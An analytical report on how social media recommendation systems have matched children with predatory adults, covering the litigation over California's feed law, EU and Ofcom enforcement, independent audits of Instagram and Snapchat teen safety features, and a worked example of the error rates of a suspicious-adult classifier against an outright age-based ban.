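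NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged California's act in November 2024. It argued that the act was too broad and vague and violated the First Amendment, according to Reuters' *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025). The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected most of the challenge in September 2025.

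The court upheld the private-account rule under intermediate scrutiny, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*. This test is less demanding than the strict scrutiny courts usually apply to laws that target the content of speech. The court held that the outcome on personalised feeds could differ between companies, so the companies would have to take part in the litigation themselves. Meta, Google and its subsidiary YouTube, and TikTok then brought their own cases.

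In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that gives First Amendment protection to edited compilations of other people's speech. Meta compared its feeds to a newspaper and argued that a state could not stop editors from choosing articles to suit local readers. It also argued that the act would make it harder to demote posts that teenagers might find upsetting but that break no rule. California can partly answer the second argument, because the feed that parents can choose may still take account of a child's age, so Meta could demote such posts there for all 14-year-olds, though not for a particular one.

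On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila of the federal district court in San Jose refused to block the feed provisions in *Meta v. Bonta*. According to PPC Land, he divided the companies' systems into two stages. In the first, the software removes posts that break the platform's rules. Davila considered this expressive because people write the rules and decide what belongs on the platform. In the second, the software ranks the remaining posts by predicted engagement. He found that this ranking conveys no message, and called the resulting feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

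The companies replied that their engineers make expressive choices when designing the ranking, including the choice to pursue engagement. Davila held that setting a system to maximise engagement isn't, on its own, a message. He also adopted the Electronic Privacy Information Center's description of ranking systems as "designed to evaluate users, not messages", which came from a brief by the privacy group supporting California.

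Davila accurately describes the predictions at the core of ranking, but real systems don't divide neatly into his two stages. Many ranking formulas include penalties for toxicity or nudity, which reflect human judgements about content even though they act on the score. He anticipated some of this difficulty by warning that a little moderation does not make a whole feed expressive, but the appeals court may want to know how much moderation would.

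Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) points out that the ruling could hurt future plaintiffs, because a company has a better argument that Section 230 protects it from liability if its feed merely reflects what users say. The day after Davila's order, the New Mexico judge took nearly the opposite view of the First Amendment when he declined to order Meta to redesign its algorithms.

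Neither state's feed law shows whether a legislature could restrict which adults are recommended a child's account or video. Davila's reasoning would help defend a ban on suggesting minors to adults they aren't connected to, because it depends on who the two users are and not on what either has said. A ban on recommending videos that feature children would be harder to defend, because applying it requires examining a video's content.

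The August order is preliminary, and Davila acknowledged that further evidence could change the result. The companies have appealed. Later that month, Davila refused to suspend the feed provisions during the appeal because the companies had not shown that compliance would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can therefore enforce the provisions for now.

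### Enforcement and evidence of effect

Regulators have mostly pursued what platforms show to children. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. It reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta in July and expects the company to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. PPC Land's reports on the two findings don't mention platforms suggesting minors to adults.

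Ofcom opened a case against TikTok on 16 July 2026, after TikTok and YouTube declined to promise any significant changes to their feeds. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026), the regulator is examining whether TikTok protects children from harmful content and identifies users' ages effectively. It can fine TikTok £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation could indirectly affect children's contact with adults, because a platform that identifies more of its under-18 users can apply its other protections to them.

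Murray (2026) reports in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Britain's online safety minister also laid amendments before Parliament in November 2026 to strengthen the codes. The amendments recommend removing illegal content from children's feeds and banning users who share CSAM. Neither measure covers a legal video of a child in an adult's feed. Ofcom's 2025 proposal for live streams was more relevant. DIGIT reports that Ofcom wanted platforms to prevent viewers from commenting on children's streams or sending the children gifts.

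Ofcom's surveys offer little sign that British children's feeds have improved. In late 2025, 73 per cent of those aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing or hearing harmful content online in the previous four weeks, about the same as that spring. More than a third of them had come across it while scrolling through a feed. But the surveys cover content such as bullying and hatred, so they don't measure whether platforms now suggest fewer children to adults.

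The NSPCC, a British children's charity, reported in November 2025 that police had logged 7,263 offences of sexual communication with a child in a year, the highest number yet. Where police could identify the platform, 40 per cent of cases involved Snapchat. WhatsApp accounted for 9 per cent, as did Facebook and Instagram. WhatsApp doesn't recommend people, so some offenders who used it presumably met the child elsewhere.

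The figures predate Snap's promise, so they could serve as a baseline for judging its new defaults. A fall in recorded offences on Snapchat alone would be encouraging but ambiguous, since offenders might have moved to other services and police do not learn of every offence. Ofcom could measure the effect more directly by requiring Snap to count how often it suggested children to adults before and after the change. The same count from Meta would help show whether its filter is a fair substitute for the default it has not adopted.

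### What a minimum age leaves untouched

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Britain plans a similar ban, which should take effect in spring 2027, according to The Next Web's *Ofcom opens a child safety investigation into TikTok*. A platform can't suggest a 14-year-old's account if she doesn't have one, so an effective ban would prevent many introductions.

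But a minimum age applies only to account holders, so it does not affect parent-run accounts or platforms' recommendations of them. A 14-year-old gymnast who loses her account might even move to one her mother runs, where the default settings for teenagers would not apply.

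## What the cases share and which constraints worked

Many of these rules apply to the wrong accounts or the wrong material, so they don't stop recommendation systems from connecting children with predatory adults. Comparing the main cases makes it easier to see which constraint suits each kind of connection.

| Case | Engagement the match produced | What the system recommended | Was the material legal? | When the company knew, at the latest |
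|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube home videos | Watch time | Videos | Almost all of it | February 2019, from press reports |
| Meta's friend and follow suggestions | Friend and follow requests | People | No material involved | 2018, by Meta's own account |
| Instagram's sellers and buyers | Follows | Mainly people | No, though the posts were rarely explicit | June 2023, from researchers |
| Parent-run accounts | Likes, comments and follows | Videos and people | Mostly | 2020, from a review before Reels launched |
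| TikTok live streams | Viewing time and gifts | Live streams | Not always | April 2022, from a press report |

In most of these cases, software that inspects posts would have found little to remove. The cases differ more in whether the recommendation lets a stranger watch a child or contact one, and a live stream allows both.

The dates in the last column depend on what has become public. Lawsuits have exposed far more of Meta's internal documents on this subject than of YouTube's, so YouTube may have known earlier than the table shows. Meta's date comes from its own defence that it began work on restrictions in 2018, which implies that it knew of a problem by then. The date for parent-run accounts comes from two former employees' description of the Reels review.

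The incentive for children to post more revealing videos has also lasted. In 2019 Kaiser and Rauchfleisch noticed that a more revealing home video on YouTube drew far more views than the others. In 2025 testers working with Fairplay found Instagram accounts of girls who appeared to be under 13, whose videos usually got hundreds of views. More revealing videos on the same accounts got tens of thousands, and some drew sexual comments from adults. Neither group could see who the viewers were, and the examples they noticed were probably the most striking ones. But a child who looked at her own view counts on either platform would have learned that more revealing videos drew more views. Instagram once let users hide view counts, then replaced that option with one for hiding share counts, without announcing the change.

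### Accident, acceptance and evasion

Companies may have connected children with predatory adults by accident, because they chose engagement as a proxy for what users value and did not foresee this result. State and school-district lawyers argue that companies knew about the harm and accepted it for growth. The companies tend to stress deliberate abuse by people who evade their defences. All three explanations can be true of the same platform at different times.

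Most of the cases probably began by accident. None of the internal documents quoted in them shows an engineer setting out to serve predatory adults. Meta's staff wrote in 2019 that the recommendation algorithms had worked as intended, which is consistent with an accident because the aim was to get people to follow more accounts. Reels is harder to explain as an accident if a safety review did warn Meta before the launch.

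A recommendation system may connect children with predatory adults by accident, but this becomes the company's choice when the company knows about it, has a workable way to reduce it, and rejects that fix to protect growth. Knowledge alone isn't enough, because fixes take time and some would do more harm than good.

Meta's decision on private accounts meets all of these conditions. The company had counted its recommendations to groomers more than a year before it dropped the 2020 plan, and an employee wrote that the reason for dropping it was growth. There is less evidence about account suggestions themselves. The claim that executives refused to stop suggesting adults to minors comes from reporting on New Mexico's complaint and includes little about their reasons.

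Paid subscriptions to parent-run accounts are nearly as clear a case, though the evidence comes from The Wall Street Journal's sources. Meta's staff warned about the buyers in 2023, and Meta then expanded subscriptions to new markets before its filter for those buyers was ready.

By June 2019 YouTube also knew about the matching and could identify videos of children, but it refused to stop recommending them. Without internal documents, it is hard to say how much creators' audiences and advertising revenue each influenced that decision. The matching was no longer an accident by then, but the evidence doesn't establish that YouTube put growth ahead of children's safety.

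TikTok is harder to classify. It raised the minimum age for live-stream hosts to 18 six months after the Forbes article, which suggests it had not simply accepted the harm. But it could not reliably enforce the limit, and according to untested allegations in Utah's complaint, it had planned in 2021 to ban hosts less often.

Users also evaded the platforms' safeguards. Groomers lied about their age to get past Meta's message limits, sellers respelled blocked hashtags, and people opened new accounts after platforms removed their old ones. At the New Mexico trial, Meta spent a good deal of time describing how often teenagers work around its safety tools. The judge of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court contrasted this with the company's "exasperated surprise" that people had misused its chatbots, which he considered foreseeable. A company that expects users to evade its defences can plan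 for that.

Evasion explains why defences fail, but not why the platforms were recommending children's accounts to predatory adults in the first place. A man who follows young gymnasts under his own name and age can be shown more of them without evading anything, because that is how the system normally works. Sometimes the platform's own software also undoes a defence. In July 2025, testers working with Fairplay found that a search that had led to young girls' accounts in 2023 no longer did, but Instagram's autocomplete suggested a longer version that led to similar accounts.

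### Independent tests of Teen Accounts

Meta answers much of the criticism by pointing to Teen Accounts, the settings it has applied to teenagers on Instagram since September 2024. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who later testified in New Mexico, tested them in March 2025. In June and July he worked on a second round of tests with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Fairplay and other campaign groups published the results that September.

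The testers started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements and tested 47. They left out two that would have required them to upload harmful content and four that weren't mainly about safety. They set up accounts to act as teenagers, supervising parents, and adults or teenagers trying to reach a minor. A feature got a red rating if it had disappeared or someone could get around it in less than three minutes. It got yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked well and was on by default.

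The ratings were red for 30 features, yellow for 9 and green for 8. Of the 24 features meant to prevent unwanted contact or bullying, 13 were red, 6 yellow and 5 green.

These totals are a poor measure of how safe Instagram is. They count every announcement equally, so a tool for deleting several comments at once has the same weight as the block on strangers' messages. The scale is also strict, because under its written criteria a feature that users have to switch on can't get green, however well it works. The individual results are more useful:

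- In March, adults could start private conversations with teenagers who didn't follow them, four years after Meta said it would prevent this. Meta had closed the gap by the second round, but it left the existing conversations in place and gave the teenagers no notice.
- Instagram kept suggesting adult strangers to the teenage accounts, including adults in other countries. Once a teenager followed one, he could message her.
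- Some follow requests from adult strangers came with a warning. Instagram's own suggestions of adult strangers did not.

The testers also saw no sign of the suspicious-adult filter that Meta introduced in 2021, but it may never have applied to their accounts.

Meta said the report misrepresented its work on teenagers' safety, according to The Independent. The testers acknowledged that they did not measure how often teenagers encountered harm, which they wrote would require surveys or Meta's own data.

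The Cybersafety Research Center, which the same two universities run together, carried out the larger audit of June 2026, in which 51 of 86 features on four platforms failed. Its researchers spent seven months on the tests, with support from the campaigning non-profit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* reports that Instagram failed on 66 per cent of its 29 features and Snapchat on 73 per cent. Instagram's rate is close to the 64 per cent of features that were rated red in 2025, but the two audits used different feature lists and criteria, so the figures can't show whether Instagram improved.

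The 2026 tests confirmed that new teenage accounts on Instagram were private and that adults could not start a conversation with a teenager who didn't follow them. If the teenager wrote first, however, the adult could reply without any restriction or warning. Meta told Duffy that the feature was working as intended, because such a message indicates that the teenager wants to connect. This is reasonable when a 16-year-old writes to a football coach, but less so when Instagram suggested the adult to the teenager.

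Instagram was still prompting teenage accounts to connect with unknown men, according to a New York Times article republished as The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026). The Times repeated many of the researchers' tests and got the same results. Snapchat had said in 2023 that it would suggest teenagers only to people who shared several friends with them. In 2026 it frequently recommended strangers to teenage test accounts, and was still doing so nearly a month after the researchers told the company.

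A Snap spokesperson objected that the researchers had tried to bypass safeguards and did not represent typical users. That objection is fair for some of the tests, but a teenager can see Snapchat's friend suggestions without bypassing any safeguards. Meta called the audit "fundamentally flawed" and said some features had seemed missing only because the tests had not triggered them. It also said teenagers were experiencing less unwanted contact, though Duffy's article gives no figure.

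Platforms' promises are often too vague to test. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025), by researchers at New York University and elsewhere, examined 352 press releases and safety posts from 2019 to 2024. Lexie Matsumoto, who worked on the 2026 audit, told the Times that companies use phrases such as "We make it difficult" without describing what they do. Meta's 2025 promise to "avoid recommending" parent-run accounts to suspicious adults is also hard to test, because if a tester found one such recommendation, Meta could still say it had avoided many others.

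### The constraints in order of evidence

Several companies, testers and researchers have measured aspects of the constraints that platforms adopted. Even the best evidence is indirect, because none of these measurements compares the number of matches between children and predatory adults before and after a change. The table is ordered from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Constraint | Who measured what | Baseline | Evasion or cost |
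|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | YouTube counted tens of millions of videos on which it had switched off comments | The same videos with comments | Creators lost contact with viewers, and YouTube could still recommend the videos |
| Private defaults | Testers found new teenage accounts private in 2026 | None for harm | False ages, and a predicted 2.2 per cent fewer teenagers a day within five years |
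| Banning a pairing | Testers found strangers' messages to teenagers blocked in mid-2025 and 2026 | March 2025, when some got through | False ages, and teenagers who write first |
| Excluding content | Stanford researchers found searches fully blocked in September 2023 | Earlier that year, when users could click past a warning | Sellers altered the blocked terms |
| Ranking penalties | Google reported over 50 per cent fewer views from recommendations of borderline content | Before its limits of January 2019 | No separate figure for videos of children |
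| Filtering suspicious adults | Meta's audit found 1.4 million potential violators recommended to teenagers in one day in 2022 | None from before the filter | New accounts, and men whom nobody reports |
| Changing the objective | Researchers measured viewers' preferences and time spent | Feeds ranked for engagement or by the platform's usual method | No measurement of harm to children |

Removing a feature comes first because its direct effect is hardly in doubt. Strangers can't meet in a comment section that has been removed, and YouTube did not need a model to infer anyone's motives. The drawback is that everybody loses the feature. A company also has to remove the right feature and enforce the removal, and Meta at first failed to enforce its removal of subscriptions to parent-run accounts.

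Private defaults have been independently confirmed to work as described. Meta's staff predicted that they would prevent millions of unwanted interactions a day, but nobody outside Meta has seen a count from after the change. Some teenagers will also choose public accounts to gain followers. The 2025 testers found that Instagram required a parent's approval for this but didn't warn the parent or the teenager about the added risk.

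A May 2026 study by the London School of Economics (LSE) and the 5Rights Foundation found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Few people change their settings, so such a shift would probably leave more children with whichever ones the company prefers.

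The evidence for banning pairings between adults and teenagers comes from limits on messaging rather than on recommendations. Instagram doesn't let adults start conversations with teenagers they aren't connected to. This rule depends on who the two people are, as would a ban on recommending teenagers to adults. Outsiders can check such a rule in minutes, because a single message that gets through proves a fault. Béjar found a fault this way, and Meta had fixed it by April. A filter for suspicious adults can't be checked as simply.

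The New Mexico order should eventually allow a proper test of limits on recommendations. Once the ban applies, Meta could compare how many follow requests teenagers in New Mexico and Arizona get from unconnected adults, before and after the change. The comparison wouldn't work if Meta made the same change everywhere.

No platform in these cases has excluded all videos of children from recommendations, and people quickly adapt to narrower exclusions. After sellers altered the hashtags that platforms had blocked, the Stanford Internet Observatory advised platforms to keep human investigators on the problem, because fixed lists of terms go out of date.

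Google's figure for borderline content suggests that a platform can halve recommendations of a whole category within months. But the figure is weak evidence about children's videos, and Google may have used bans instead of penalties.

Meta's suspicious-adult filter ranks low even though the company has invested heavily in it. The 2022 audit counted potential violators who got through a year after the filter launched, but without an earlier count, we can't tell whether the number had fallen. The filter may well have prevented many matches, but its task is difficult partly because of the numbers involved.

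### One million adults and a classifier

Suppose a platform has one million adult users, roughly the number who used Instagram in New Mexico in March 2024, and one in a thousand of them poses a risk to minors. The platform then has 1,000 risky adults and 999,000 harmless ones. The one-in-a-thousand rate and the error rates below are invented.

A suspicious-adult classifier gives each adult a score, and the company decides how high a score has to be before it acts. At a middle setting, the classifier might miss 20 per cent of the risky adults and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If 1,000 out of a million adults were a risk, it would catch 800 of them but also flag 9,990 harmless adults, so only about 7 per cent of the people it flagged would be a risk. The 1 per cent error rate produces so many false flags because harmless adults outnumber risky ones 999 to 1.

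| Setting | Risky adults missed | Harmless adults flagged | Share of flagged adults who are a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: misses 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| Middle: misses 20%, wrongly flags 1% | 200 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Broad: misses 5%, wrongly flags 10% | 50 | 99,900 | 1% |

The best setting depends on what the platform does with the people the classifier flags. If it closes their accounts, even the cautious setting is hard to defend, because two thirds of them have done nothing wrong. If it only stops suggesting children to them, the broad setting looks much better, because nearly 100,000 harmless adults would no longer see suggestions of teenagers they aren't connected to, and most would never notice.

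Missing even a few adults matters, because each of them can receive many suggestions. If every risky adult would see ten suggested teenagers a week without the classifier, the 200 whom the middle setting misses would still receive 104,000 suggestions a year in total. The classifier would tend to miss men who watch without writing to anyone and men whose accounts were too new to have a history to judge.

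The platform could also flag every adult, which would have the same effect as a blanket ban on recommending minors to unconnected adults. It would then miss no risky adults, but it would also withhold suggestions of teenagers from all 999,000 harmless ones. A platform that accepts the broad setting has little reason not to go this far, unless it places a high value on introducing adults to teenagers they don't know.

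### What wrong ages do to a ban

A blanket ban requires a platform to know who is under 18, but not to judge anyone's intentions. The table shows the share of possible matches between risky adults and children that each rule would prevent. The figures are based on the classifier's middle setting and an assumption, in line with Meta's internal estimates, that 35 per cent of teenagers have registered as adults.

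| Situation | Ban on recommending minors to adults | Filter for suspicious adults |
|---|---|---|
| All ages are correct | 100% | 80% |
| 35% of teenagers are registered as adults | 65% | 52% |
| A parent runs the child's account | 0% | 0%, or 80% if the platform recognises that the account features a child |

Incorrect account ages weaken both rules by the same proportion. Adults who register as teenagers are a further problem because the ban would treat them as teenagers' peers.

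The last row reverses the order, because only the filter can protect a six-year-old whose mother holds the account. For these children, platforms can either stop recommending such accounts to any unconnected adult, which would take away the audience many parents want, or rely on a classifier that will miss some of the men.

Some age errors get worse with time. The 2025 testers give the example of a ten-year-old who tells Instagram she is 13. When she is 15, Instagram treats her as 18 and removes its protections for teenagers.

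Platforms can correct false ages by estimating users' real ages from their behaviour, but the New Mexico judge found this much harder at 13 than at 18. People near 18 often have a driving licence, a passport or a record of purchases, which a 12-year-old usually lacks. The federal law on children's privacy also restricts the data that Meta could use to train a model to recognise children that young. The judge said this restriction hindered Meta's efforts, though he didn't criticise the law's purpose.

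Béjar and his colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that most platforms can already detect accounts that might belong to children under 13 precisely enough to act, and need to ask for proof of age only when they have a reason to doubt someone's age. The judge's order is fairly similar. Meta must ask users in New Mexico for proof of age if it predicts they are under 13, and mark their accounts for deletion if they don't provide it within 30 days. The disagreement is mainly about how many children the prediction will find.

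Meta can also mistake adults for minors. New Mexico had 1,030,640 adult Instagram users in March 2024, so for each 1% misclassified, about 10,300 people would have to prove their age or live with a teenager's restrictions. The order requires an appeals process for them.

The Stanford researchers doubted that age verification would help much against the sale of self-generated CSAM on Instagram, because the sellers posted nothing explicit there. They were considering age verification alone. Reliable ages would be more useful combined with a ban on recommending minors to adults. Instagram could then no longer suggest a 15-year-old seller who claimed to be 19 to adult buyers, although they could still find her by searching.

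### Experiments with other objectives

Changing the recommendation system's objective is the most ambitious constraint and the one with the least evidence behind it. It would remove what causes the system to match children with predatory adults, instead of blocking those matches afterwards.

The experiments on prosocial ranking and on ranking news feeds by stated preference measured what viewers wanted and how long they stayed. Neither measured which adults a system shows to children or which children it shows to adults.

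Platforms may also give stated preferences so little weight in their ranking formulas that a survey answer or a "not interested" button can't change a feed much. In 2025 Béjar and his colleagues marked a series of videos of graphic injuries as "not interested" on a teenage test account, and Instagram kept showing similar ones.

An experiment on this harm would have to measure what happens to the child. A platform could add a term for children's safety to the ranking for a random half of its teenage accounts, then count the unwanted requests each half received, but the two halves would affect each other. Suppose a group of men would normally see ten suggested teenagers from each half. If the new ranking removed the ten in the protected half, the system might replace them with ten more from the other half. The measured difference would then be twenty, twice the real effect, and the unprotected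 teenagers would get more attention from these men than before. Changing the ranking for whole regions at once would avoid most of this distortion.
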